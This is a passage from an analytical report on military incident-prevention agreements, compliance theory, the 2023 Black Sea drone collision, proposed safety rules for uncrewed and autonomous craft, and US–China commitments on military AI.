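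| The 1972 naval rule | Klimburg's equivalent |
|---|---|
| Follow the international collision regulations | Follow the 11 norms of state behaviour that a UN expert group agreed in 2015 |
| Don't stage mock attacks | Don't leave files in a power grid's network that serve no purpose except to prepare an attack |
| Don't shine searchlights at a ship's bridge | Don't scan another state's networks excessively |
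| Don't manoeuvre in busy traffic lanes | Don't hold exercises or run operations that disrupt civilian services |
| Don't "embarrass" a ship while watching it | Don't spy so destructively that, say, a foreign ministry has to disconnect itself from the internet |

Klimburg would also borrow from the 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, under which the two sides could mark out areas for special caution. In cyberspace, these could include the networks that control nuclear weapons and the large exchanges that carry internet traffic.

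Bahney and colleagues first object that the political conditions are wrong, because the 1972 naval agreement was a product of détente and the major powers now compete without restraint. Klimburg concedes that a deal between Washington and Moscow alone was out of the question for the moment, and suggests a wider one through the OSCE or the United Nations. The objection explains why such an agreement would be hard to sign, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect one to fail once signed, since the naval agreement lasted beyond détente.

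Their objection about territory is stronger. Cyberspace has no accepted equivalent of the high seas, so an intruder is always on a network in some state's territory. Klimburg answers that cyber forces, like navies, often operate in a domain that borders don't divide neatly, and have to take account of civilian traffic. But the naval agreement didn't help in the Black Sea in 1988, when the dispute was about whether the ships had a right to be there. Nearly every hack raises the same question about the intruder.

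The two sides also disagree about whether accidents can happen. Bahney and colleagues say that two intruders who meet on a network can't collide as ships do, and that nobody brandishes malicious software at an adversary. Klimburg worries more about misreading, because a defender who finds foreign code in a power grid may not be able to tell whether it is there to spy or to prepare an attack. The ban on mock attacks at sea addresses the same danger. Klimburg's argument is stronger here, especially since his opponents themselves complain that Russia penetrates American critical infrastructure.

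Even so, rules to prevent misreading wouldn't help much with the problems that trouble Washington most, because those are deliberate. Bahney and colleagues list intellectual property theft, election interference and Russia's tolerance of ransomware gangs. They prefer to set limits through UN norms and a more forceful American response, and to use existing channels for crisis talks. They add that tensions over hacking have only risen since the agreement between Obama and Xi, which they date to 2014. The agreement was actually made in September 2015, and the error matters because the earlier date would make the fall in intrusions that FireEye recorded seem to follow the agreement.

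Klimburg thinks the existing lines are part of the problem. In his view, a hotline between political leaders can be ineffective, as it was in 2016, unless the officers who run cyber operations also talk regularly. Few such exchanges exist. He also proposes that unanswered inquiries go automatically to more senior officials, up to a minister if necessary.

His least convincing claim is that such an agreement could work without clear attribution of attacks. A government can't accuse another of breaking a rule without knowing who broke it. It could still ask whether the code in its power grid belonged to the other side, and warn that it would treat any more such code as preparation for an attack. If the other government denied that the code was its own, it would find it harder to protest when the defenders removed it, just as Moscow found it harder to protest after Khasham.

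## Does citing an agreement restrain conduct? The cases and studies compared

The disputes described so far differ in several ways that could explain why some complaints seem to have worked and others did not. The table compares twelve of these disputes. A complaint counts as private if a government made it to the other side without publishing it at the time.

| Dispute | Was the rule clear? | Could the other side see the breach? | Private or public? | Who handled it | What followed |
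|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet harassment raised at naval reviews, up to 1983 | Partly, since "well clear" is a judgement | Yes | Private | Naval officers | The practices stopped, by the American account |
| Soviet harassment of the search for flight 007, 1983 | Mostly | Yes | Private | Naval officers | The harassment stopped |
| Chinese intercepts near Hainan, 2000–2001 | No rule for pilots | Yes | Formal protest, then public | Diplomats and political leaders | A collision, then safer flying |
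| Low passes over USS Donald Cook, 2016 | Yes | Yes, on film | Public, and probably private | Spokesmen, possibly naval officers | More low passes within a year |
| Russian interference in the US election, 2016 | No rule against it | Partly, after months | Both | Political leaders and the nuclear centres | The interference continued |
| Chinese commercial hacking, 2015–2018 | Only if the purpose is known | Rarely | Mostly public | Political leaders and prosecutors | Intrusions fell, but the fall began before the promise |
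| Troop movements in Ladakh, 2020 | No agreed line or troop ceiling | Yes, but not who had crossed | Both | Ministers and commanders | Talks went on; the standoff lasted until 2024 |
| Gunfire in Ladakh, September 2020 | Yes | Audible, but the shooter was in dispute | Public | Spokesmen | Each side denied firing; no gun battle |
| Chinese intercepts, 2021–2023 | Partly | Yes, on film | Public | Pentagon officials | Intercepts continued until at least September 2023 |
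| Russian flights in Syria, 2023 | The text was secret | Yes, on film | Both | Hotline officers and spokesmen | Worse in July, then fewer violations for a while |
| North Korean violations and satellite launch, 2022–2024 | Yes at the border, but no rule on satellites | Yes | Public | Political leaders | Both sides dropped the agreement |
| The attack at Pahalgam, 2025 | The river treaty has no rule on terrorism | The attack, but not who backed it | Public | Political leaders | India still suspends the treaty |

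### What goes with restraint

The first two rows show the complaints that most plausibly worked. In both, American naval officers complained privately to Soviet officers about conduct that both sides could see. The other rows give only limited support to the idea that this combination makes complaints effective.

Citing an agreement rarely seems to restrain a state unless the breach is visible. There is no good evidence that a complaint changed what the hackers did in either of the hacking disputes. But visibility is far from enough, since Russian pilots flew low over American destroyers in front of cameras and then did it again. Clear rules also have a mixed record. In Ladakh, soldiers mostly kept to the ban on gunfire but ignored the equally clear procedure for face-offs.

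Private complaints may seem more effective than public ones partly because of how complaints become known. Governments often go public after a private protest has failed, so public complaints tend to involve more stubborn disputes. A private complaint usually becomes known because a participant talks about it, and people prefer to talk about their successes, as Lehman and Foley did. At least one private complaint is known to have failed, when an American telephone call in June 2016 did not end the Russian bombing of al-Tanf.

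Restraint is most closely associated with whether the accused government wanted the incidents to happen, which the table leaves out. This explanation can easily become circular, because anyone can say afterwards that a government that stopped must have valued the agreement. It is safer where the evidence of motive predates the complaint. A Soviet captain told the Americans in 1971 that his side wanted some controls, twelve years before the search for flight 007. Jiang Zemin demanded an end to American reconnaissance flights twenty years before the intercepts of 2021.

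Twelve disputes can't prove much. If each of five factors could only be present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and most would have no case. The cases aren't independent either, since the United States is a party to eight of them. Governments also tend to complain when things are unusually bad, so things are likely to improve the next month whether or not anyone complains.

### Chayes and Chayes: states usually mean to comply

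Scholars of compliance have argued about the same question, though mostly for larger treaties than these. *Paths to Compliance* (2003) describes it as a debate between enforcement, which relies on monitoring and sanctions, and management, which treats a breach as a problem for the parties to solve together.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, made the best-known case for management. They assume that states tend to comply with their agreements, though they are often credited with showing it. They say that nobody can measure this tendency, and give the example of trying to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find the assumption a more useful starting point than its opposite, and they give reasons to think it plausible. Officials don't have time to recalculate the value of every promise, so they follow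 the rule unless something has changed. The parties have also shaped the treaty to suit their interests, and most officials feel some obligation to obey it.

On this view, deliberate violation is rare. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or the changes it promised take time. An accused government that offers one of these explanations is defending itself much as it would in court, but usually without a judge. Chayes and Chayes argue that the exchange of accusation and defence partly makes up for this by clarifying what the rule means.

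Examples from arms control suggest that staying silent about a breach can encourage a larger one. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required certain Soviet radars to be on the edge of the country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the earlier American silence had contributed to the choice of site. The United States also tested limits by putting opaque shelters over missile silos during building work, although it had promised not to hide such things from Soviet satellites. A later treaty settled the matter by banning shelters that interfered with verification.

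Some of the bilateral cases fit this account well. In 1980 a Pentagon legal adviser persuaded the US Navy not to postpone its review in Moscow, partly by warning that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach. In September 2016 Russian officers telephoned to say that American aircraft were hitting Syrian government soldiers, and the Americans stopped at once without being threatened. The account fits much less well when a government creates danger on purpose, as when Russian pilots dropped flares in front of American drones.

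### Downs, Rocke and Barsoom: most promises are easy

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but doubt that this shows what the management school thinks it does. They imagine a school board member who favours cuts to music budgets. She compares fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse far less, with fifteen in a rival district that has kept its funding, and finds about equally few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to break.

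This is a selection effect, and it can be misleading. Suppose governments would keep 95 per cent of easy promises and 40 per cent of hard ones, and that nine promises in ten are easy. They would then keep almost 90 per cent of their promises overall, but that figure would be a poor guide to whether they would keep the next hard one.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger penalties. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and value each round at 0.95 times the one before. Threatening to return to high tariffs for two rounds is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Even a threat to end cooperation for good can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits.

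Several of the promises that India, Pakistan and China kept required little of them. India and Pakistan give up almost nothing by exchanging lists of nuclear sites. India and China had already avoided gunfire for 21 years when they banned it. The negotiators of the 2014 US–China memorandum also settled for easier promises, reaching agreement by leaving out the reconnaissance flights that the two governments were arguing about.

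A few promises that were harder to keep also lasted. North Korea left its guard posts empty for about five years, possibly because the South could have resumed surveillance flights. That explanation would fit the argument of Downs and colleagues, which doesn't require a court or a formal penalty. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai credits them with showing that the expectation of punishment helped to sustain some US–Soviet arms agreements that had no enforcement provisions. The Indus Waters Treaty is harder to explain this way. India accepted limits on its dams for more than sixty years, although Pakistan, downstream, had few ways to punish a breach. India got the three eastern rivers in return, but some sense of obligation probably also helped keep it compliant.

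Both schools think it helps to make breaches visible, but for different reasons. Advocates of management think the likelihood of discovery discourages cheating by itself, whereas Downs and colleagues think discovery matters because the other side can then respond. Downs and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Two American aircraft carriers were nearly 36,000 tons each when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected.

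Their argument also fits poorly with the law on countermeasures. They say a penalty works if the violator loses at least as much as it gained from the violation, whatever the harm to the victim. Under the law, the permitted size of a countermeasure depends mainly on the injury. If a dangerous pass is worth 5 to the government that orders it and harms the victim by only 2, a response limited to 2 would be lawful but would not deter another pass.

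Overall, Chayes and Chayes seem right about misunderstandings, and Downs and colleagues about deliberate pressure, but an injured government often doesn't know which it is facing.

### Morrow: what happened when both sides had ratified

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow tested compliance on far more cases than anyone could study one by one, using a dataset that Morrow and Jo (2006) had built. The figures here come from *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft of his later book.

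The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They span nine subjects, including prisoners of war, civilians, chemical and biological weapons, and conduct at sea. Each case is one side's treatment of one enemy on one subject, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners count as two cases. Researchers scored how serious the violations were and how often they happened, and Morrow combined the scores into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent little or none.

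Enemies tended to behave alike. In more than half of the pairings both sides were at the same level of compliance, and in over 90 per cent they were no more than one level apart. This reciprocity was strongest when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Allowing for other factors, Morrow estimates that each side's response to the other's violations was then between 28 and 162 per cent stronger than when only one side or neither had ratified. Full compliance was also somewhat more likely, but the effect was smaller. Joint ratification therefore did more to make states respond to violations in kind than to prevent the first violation. Democracies that had ratified behaved better than those that had not, but ratification made little difference to other states' conduct.

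Citing an agreement implies a threat to retaliate, and these results support the idea behind that threat, because states do retaliate more reliably over rules that both have accepted. The results don't show that complaining works, since Morrow measured conduct, not protests. He recorded the date of each side's first violation where he could, but each score covers a whole war, so the data don't show how the two sides responded to each other after that. They also don't show how often fear of retaliation prevented a violation, since two sides that both comply may simply be restraining themselves. Selection affects the results too, because a state that plans to use a weapon has good reason not to ratify a ban on it.

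In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's finished book, Chilton describes the book's most striking example. About 4 per cent of western soldiers in German camps died in the Second World War, against 57 per cent of Soviet ones. Morrow argues this was because the western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not. Nazi plans for the peoples of the east explain the difference at least as well. Chilton also doubts that the findings will carry over to later wars, because almost every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions and membership is no longer strong evidence of a government's intentions. This objection is weaker for a recent agreement between two governments that could easily have declined to sign.

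Morrow found that compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Soldiers can't use gas unless commanders supply it, but any armed soldier can shoot a civilian. Conduct at sea ranked nearer the top because captains make the decisions there. Morrow argues that violations by individuals make it hard to tell whether the other government is trying to comply, and that retaliation for them can start a feud neither government wanted. The worst records, however, usually came from state policy. When individuals were responsible for violations, overall compliance was still high about two-thirds of the time, but when the state was responsible, it was low or absent in nearly three-fifths of cases.

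Morrow also argues that the laws of war confine retaliation to the subject of the violation, so a state responds to the abuse of prisoners by abusing prisoners, not by using gas. In the peacetime disputes, however, governments protested about other matters by suspending agreements that could have kept preventing accidents or sharing out water. China suspended naval talks over a visit to Taiwan, Russia suspended a flight-safety memorandum over a missile strike, and India suspended a river treaty over a massacre.

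### Bouchard: did the capital order it?

A complaint about the conduct of a ship or aircraft usually goes to a government, but the government may not have ordered that conduct. In his Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, Bouchard (1988) argues that two states in a crisis interact at three levels at once: between national leaders, major commands, and the forces on the scene. He calls the levels decoupled when commanders make choices that their leaders would not have made. Slow communications, vague orders, a fast-moving encounter or disobedience can cause this.

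Bouchard studied eight episodes involving the US Navy between 1958 and 1987, four of them crises and four attacks on single ships. Commanders' actions sometimes diverged from what leaders intended, but no clash on the scene grew into a wider fight that leaders had not chosen. He credits caution up the chain of command, communication between the two sides, and unwritten rules that both observed. His cases are all American, and eight are too few to rule out a rare disaster.

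One case began on 2 August 1964, when the destroyer USS Maddox fought North Vietnamese torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin. American leaders thought a local commander might have attacked without orders. President Johnson ruled out reprisals and sent Hanoi a protest that warned of "grave consequences" if North Vietnam attacked again. The American fleet commander had already sent the Maddox back on patrol when Johnson's order to do so arrived. Each government was trying to infer the other's intentions from acts that officers had at least partly decided on themselves.

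A protest can therefore help first because the other state's leaders learn from it what their forces have done. They can then stop conduct they didn't order, as Beijing may have done with the naval air unit on Hainan after 2001, but if they did order it, they learn only that the other side noticed. The injured side usually can't tell whether the leaders ordered it, so it makes sense to begin with a private, factual complaint. A public accusation probably makes leaders more likely to defend a captain they might otherwise have disciplined.

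A protest between governments will also arrive too late to affect the encounter it describes, which the crews have to manage by radio and signal flags. It can affect the next encounter by leading to changes in standing orders and rules of engagement, the main way leaders control forces they can't direct minute by minute. The US Navy made such a change when the Soviets objected to how its aircraft joined up on Soviet bombers.

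### Fewer incidents, less escalation, better excuses

People who say that an agreement "works" may mean that incidents become rarer, that they are less likely to escalate, or that the injured side can justify its response. Any of these can happen without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

The evidence on the number of incidents is the weakest. Bowers (2018), in *Escalation at Sea*, reports 422 acts between 1950 and 1984, about twelve a year, that the United States or the Soviet Union described as going beyond peaceful operations. The estimate that Pedrozo repeated is that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty after the 1972 agreement. These figures can't measure the same thing, so we don't know how much incidents fell, even if the participants were right that they did.

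Escalation is easier to study because wars are obvious, and none of the 422 acts led to one. But Bowers argues that the sea itself keeps clashes small, because a ship can withdraw without giving up territory and reinforcements are often far away. Three gun battles between the two Koreas' navies from 1999 to 2009 lasted between eight minutes and about half an hour. South Korea counted 510 North Korean provocations at sea from 1954 to 2010. Most were boats crossing into its waters and twenty were naval engagements, but none led to a wider war. So the lack of escalation after an incident at sea is poor evidence that an agreement restrained the two sides. Bowers still thinks the 1972 agreement helped by giving the two navies a way to release tension. Armies have less room to withdraw because they may lose the ground they leave, as both sides feared in Ladakh.

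Slow attribution reduces the consequences for a state that breaches an agreement, but it may also help prevent a war. After the South Korean corvette Cheonan sank in March 2010, killing 46 people, investigators took almost two months to officially attribute the sinking to a North Korean torpedo. The delay weakened the case for striking back and gave other governments time to calm the crisis.

Crisis channels can also limit escalation without reducing incidents. The hotline between American and Russian officers in Syria did not prevent the attack at Khasham or the harassment of drones, but it let the two militaries keep talking after the Americans had killed Russian mercenaries, which may have been more important.

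A complaint that restrains nobody can still help the government that makes it justify its own actions. Seoul used its count of North Korean violations to defend suspending the no-fly zones, and the Trump administration's 2018 findings on Chinese hacking helped to justify tariffs. A complaint can also help justify military force. Two days after the Maddox clash, the US Navy reported a second attack, which almost certainly never took place, and the United States bombed North Vietnam. Johnson's earlier protest made the bombing easier to defend, because Washington could say it had told Hanoi what to expect.

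The need for a justification can also restrain the accuser. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, State Department lawyers advised that the United States needed the approval of the Organization of American States to use force lawfully. Chayes and Chayes think this advice contributed to President Kennedy's choice of a naval quarantine over an air strike, though they don't claim it decided the matter.

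## The 2023 drone collision over the Black Sea and proposed rules for uncrewed systems

Negotiators wrote most of the agreements described so far for ships with captains and aircraft with pilots. On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters brought down an American drone over the Black Sea, and the 1972 naval agreement did not cover the incident. American analysts had already begun to propose rules for such encounters, partly because militaries were giving their drones and boats more autonomy.

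### The collision and the two accounts

The drone was a US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper, which a crew flies by remote control from the ground. It had taken off from Romania on a routine reconnaissance flight when two Su-27 fighters intercepted it south-west of Crimea. According to the US military, the fighters flew in front of it and dumped fuel on it several times, possibly to blind or damage it. At about 7.03 a.m. one of them hit the drone's propeller. American operators wiped the drone's software as it glided down to the sea, where it sank.

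Russia's defence ministry said that neither fighter had touched the drone and that it had crashed because of its own "harsh maneuvering". The Pentagon then released video showing the fuel and the damaged propeller. The Russian ambassador, whom the State Department had summoned, called the incident a provocation. Three days after the collision, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu gave the pilots awards.

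The two governments relied on different rules. The United States said its drone was over international waters, where any state may fly, and called the Russian flying reckless and unprofessional. Russia complained that the drone had its transponder off and was heading for "temporary" airspace that Russia had declared unilaterally during the war in Ukraine. Neither government appears to have cited the 1972 agreement in public, although dangerous flying over the high seas is one of its main subjects.

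### Does the 1972 agreement cover drones?

Thomas Shugart wrote in *Uncrewed but Confident* (War on the Rocks, May 2024) that the Russian conduct would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft. Shugart is a retired US Navy submarine officer at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

The text supports him. Article I limits "aircraft" to "manned" military craft, and the rule that pilots must approach with great caution protects only the other side's aircraft and ships. A Russian pilot therefore owed that caution to an American patrol plane but not to an MQ-9. A lawyer could answer that an MQ-9 does have a pilot, on the ground, but this stretches the ordinary meaning of "manned". The negotiators probably chose that word deliberately, since the United States was already flying reconnaissance drones in the 1960s. The definition of a warship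 also requires a crew, so the same gap exists for uncrewed ships.

The 1989 *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990) is broader in that it defines aircraft as "any military aircraft" and protects equipment as well as people, but it covers only four activities. One is interfering with the other side's command networks in a way that could damage its equipment, so a pilot who jammed an MQ-9's control link might well break the rule. Hitting the propeller is much harder to fit under the agreement. Another of the four activities is dangerously hampering the other side's forces, but only in a "Special Caution Area" that both governments have agreed to designate, and there is no public sign that they designated one in the Black Sea.

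The gap is real, but it did not prevent the Americans from complaining through naval channels. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to the fleet, applies the 1972 agreement to Air Force units too and tells commanders to report possible violations of its "letter or spirit". An officer could have told the Russian naval attaché that the collision violated the spirit of the agreement, but this complaint would have been weaker because the attaché could have cited Article I in response.

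Even a clearer text might not have protected the drone. The 2015 memorandum on flights over Syria covered drones, but Russian pilots still harassed MQ-9s there. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Shugart himself doubts that any such rules would have prevented the Black Sea collision, because nothing stops a state that wants to violate them.

### What changes when nobody is aboard

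Harassing a drone is less risky than harassing a crewed aircraft. The Hainan collision of 2001 killed a pilot and set off a crisis. In the 2023 collision the United States lost only a drone, and it protested and continued its flights. Moscow could award medals without seeming to celebrate anyone's death. Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, so the loss of a drone permits a smaller response than a death would.

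The lower stakes may also have a benefit. Shugart suggests that drones could work as a pressure valve, because one government can make its point by destroying a drone and the other can accept the loss without going to war. Incidents might then be more frequent but less dangerous. The evidence is thin, however. *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, a brief from CSIS, another Washington think tank, concluded that drones' effects on escalation are not well or consistently understood, and that governments are exploring them in live operations.

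It can also be harder to tell whether anyone ordered a manoeuvre. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out that an autonomous craft can work exactly as designed and still do something its commander would not have wanted. A human crew can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI systems of the time could not. The best models now can, though the software steering a small patrol boat may be much simpler.

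Stray drones are already causing this kind of doubt. In March 2026, during Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil ports, drones that were Ukrainian or thought to be Ukrainian crashed in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. The Baltic governments had little reason to think that Ukraine meant to attack them. Rival states would find it much harder to believe that such a flight was a mistake.

Human pilots can also leave doubt about what their government intended. US officials said Russia's defence ministry had ordered the harassment in the Black Sea, but an order to harass a drone isn't necessarily an order to hit it, especially when hitting it endangers the fighter. Still, a government can question its pilot afterwards and discipline or reward him. If the craft is autonomous, the government may have to work out what the software did, and its rival has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

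A plausible excuse weakens the threat behind a complaint. Suppose a state can blame a breach on a malfunction and escapes any penalty if the other side believes the excuse. In the game in the first section, an excuse that works half the time weakens the threat as much as suspending only half the agreement would.

The radio rules also assume a crew. Under the 1989 agreement, aircrews who come within sight of each other must listen on a set emergency frequency. Shugart notes that uncrewed craft may lack the equipment to talk on the usual frequencies, and jamming the control link could cut off the operator altogether. A captain who gets no answer to a warning can't tell whether the other side is defying it or never heard it. In June 2022, a Chinese pilot replied to an American operator with an expletive, which at least confirmed that someone was listening.

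Drones make it easier to collect evidence. The U.S. Navy instruction calls clear video "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation", and surveillance drones already carry cameras. In 2023 the American video made Russia's denial of contact hard to believe.

### From an autonomous incidents agreement to the 2024 measures

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" as an idea for discussion, without fully endorsing it. They drew on the 1972 agreement and on maritime prize law, which developed from the 12th century onwards. Prize law governed which ships a warship or privateer could attack, how ships identified themselves and what happened to captured cargo and crews. Warships and privateers were often out of contact with their governments, as an autonomous drone may be, so states had to settle the rules in advance.

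One possible rule is a "shoot-second" posture, under which an autonomous craft fires only if fired upon. If both sides adopted the rule and their machines followed it, neither side's machines would start a fight. Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that a side would hurt itself by breaking. An army that fakes a surrender, for example, teaches its enemy to ignore real ones.

They also suggested marking craft with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous they are, but acknowledged that a painted mark proves nothing about the software, unlike a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles under it. A mark that the other side trusts but misunderstands could be worse than no mark. The agreement might also keep autonomous craft out of some areas, such as demilitarised zones and airliner routes.

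In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023), Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, took up the proposal and focused on what happens after an accident. Kahn wanted governments to agree in advance on a procedure for establishing responsibility and letting both sides back down.

Shugart's 2024 report was much more specific. It deals with the United States and China in the Indo-Pacific over the next five to fifteen years, and proposes three steps:

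- The United States declares that its uncrewed craft will follow a set of safety rules, while allies and partners such as Japan and Australia make similar declarations. It keeps the right to suspend them.
- Washington and Beijing make small changes to their existing rules through the maritime consultations they already hold, again with a right to suspend.
- The two governments negotiate fuller rules on radio frequencies, sensors, control links and nuclear weapons.

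The existing US–China rules need changes because the 2014 memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* traces the problem to the memorandum's definition of a military vessel, which cites the law of the sea convention and the 2014 code for unplanned encounters. The memorandum tells commanders not to shine lights at a ship's bridge but has no equivalent rule against blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its controls. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, gave $100,000 to the CNAS project, so it is not a neutral judge of the project's value.

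The table compares the two CNAS proposals.

| | CNAS, 2021 | CNAS, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Follow agreed rules near other forces; possibly never fire first; stay out of agreed areas | Minimise hazards to other aircraft; carry no nuclear weapons |
| Marking | Show the degree of autonomy by paint, lights or flags | Use lights and markings that others can check by eye |
| Signals | Possibly broadcast the degree of autonomy | Use set radio frequencies, where feasible, to talk to crewed craft; signal a loss of control |
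| Operators and commanders | Share information about deployments in disputed areas; answer questions, possibly on a hotline | Don't blind the other side's sensors or disrupt its control links; declare any exemption |
| How a breach would be noticed | Other forces watch what the craft does | Other forces watch the craft and compare its broadcasts with their own sensors |

### Rules about what a machine visibly does

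The proposals mostly regulate a craft's visible behaviour rather than its software. Shugart sorts possible rules by whether a rival could check compliance. A rival can observe a craft's position, speed, lights and routine manoeuvres, and sometimes its weapons, but can't readily tell whether a person or a program is steering or how the craft will respond to an attack. Shugart therefore applies the same rules to remotely controlled and autonomous craft.

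Suppose two navies agree that no uncrewed boat may come within 500 metres of a crewed warship without permission, and one comes within 300. The warship's radar records the breach. The boat's owner is responsible whether an operator steered it there or the software made a mistake, so the warship's navy doesn't need to prove what anyone intended. Like the ban on gunfire near the India–China border, the rule gives both sides a specific event to argue about.

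But the injured navy still has to know whose boat it was. Shugart lists ownership as hard to verify, since several countries may buy the same model and contractors operate some craft for governments. A state could disown a boat as Russia disowned the fighters at Khasham. Markings and broadcasts would help identify the boats of honest owners, but a state planning a deniable attack would use neither.

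Some of the proposed measures also don't fit the principle. Shugart says a rival can't readily verify whether an uncrewed craft is carrying nuclear weapons, yet he recommends banning nuclear weapons on these craft and makes this the one rule that neither side may suspend. The danger may justify the ban, but a state alleging a breach would have to rely on intelligence it might not want to reveal.

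The proposed loss-of-control signal has a similar problem. It could prevent a panic if a drone's link failed and the drone flew towards a carrier, but a state could also send the signal to excuse a deliberate approach. As a partial remedy, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) suggest in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that governments share the results of safety tests on their AI models. If a government had already disclosed a fault, its claim that the fault caused an incident would be more believable. This would add evidence about the software to rules on behaviour that were meant to work without it.

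### Would states want such rules, and could they apply them?

Some governments benefit from ambiguity. Shugart and the Pentagon both think China uses risk to discourage American operations. If so, predictable drones would make that harder. A rival may also provoke a drone to see how it reacts, which reveals its programming or its operators' training. Horowitz and Scharre cite the First World War as a warning. Submarine crews could follow prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule that made drones easy to find would also expose them to attack, so states would probably stop following it in wartime.

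Shugart replies that the rules are for peacetime and that the United States should adopt them even if China refuses. CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested the idea in a tabletop exercise set in the South China Sea in 2030. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the participants concluded that adopting the rules alone would still be worthwhile. Shugart told the website that the United States would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway, so it would give up little. The declaration would therefore be easy to issue, but it would also be a shallow promise by the standard of Downs and colleagues. Its main benefit would be to make American drones more predictable to others.

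The exercise also suggested that the rules might do little in a full-blown crisis, when one or both sides could set them aside and use drones to apply pressure without killing anyone. Shugart's fuller measures allow this, because either side may exempt its uncrewed craft at any time and for as long as it likes. A government accused of a breach could declare an exemption before the next encounter. If it had to do so openly, the other side would at least be warned.

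The number of drones is a more practical difficulty. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The US Navy wants a detailed written report on each incident with Russia within 15 working days, and it could hardly produce one for every near miss between small drones. The CNAS rules at least don't require anyone to count the drones in an area, a count Shugart considers hard to verify. Computers could sort routine encounters from dangerous ones if the craft broadcast their positions, as airliners and merchant ships do. But an MQ-9 usually flies without broadcasting its position, and militaries will resist a rule requiring surveillance drones to do so. They might accept it more readily for large patrol boats, which are easier to find anyway.

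Software can also change between encounters. If an uncrewed boat has kept its distance in 100 representative meetings, an observer can be about 95 per cent confident that it comes too close in no more than 3 per cent of meetings, because a boat that did so 3 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of 100 clean meetings (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A software update could make that record useless. Even without an update, 100 calm meetings are little evidence of how the boat would respond to an attack.

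States can check whether a craft follows a rule on visible behaviour at each encounter, without predicting what its software will do. The software may change between encounters, but crews also change between voyages, and navies still hold each other responsible for their ships. However, one faulty update could make a whole fleet break the rule on the same day, before anyone could complain, and the other side might mistake this for a coordinated attack. A hotline between the operators would be most useful then, provided they could still recall or stop their craft.

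### What governments had adopted by late 2026

Governments have included drones in bilateral agreements when they wanted to. In 2018, for example, the two Koreas set separate flight limits for drones near their border. But there is no public sign that any two rival governments have signed an autonomous incidents agreement, or that the United States and China have extended their 2014 rules to uncrewed craft.

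The wider efforts are less specific or are meant mainly for civilian traffic. Representatives of more than 50 countries met near Washington in March 2024 to discuss how to apply an American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI. The declaration sets out general principles but no rules for what a drone should do when it meets a foreign warship. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has been working on model rules for uncrewed aircraft. The International Maritime Organization, also a UN agency, planned voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and binding rules for 2028, but has postponed both.

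The gap in the text of the 1972 agreement would be fairly easy to close. Washington and Moscow have already amended it twice, through the 1973 protocol and an exchange of diplomatic notes in 1998, and another exchange could extend the definition of aircraft to drones. The annual review would be the natural place to propose this change, if the two navies ever resume those meetings.

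## US–China commitments on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have no public rules for encounters between uncrewed craft, but their presidents have made broader promises about AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to War on the Rocks (2026). In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

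### The nuclear promise

The 2024 promise is the clearest of the three. It covers a single decision, and a government that let software launch a nuclear weapon would plainly break it. It was probably easy to make, since neither government has shown any wish to hand that decision to software. That makes it a shallow promise by the standard of Downs and colleagues.

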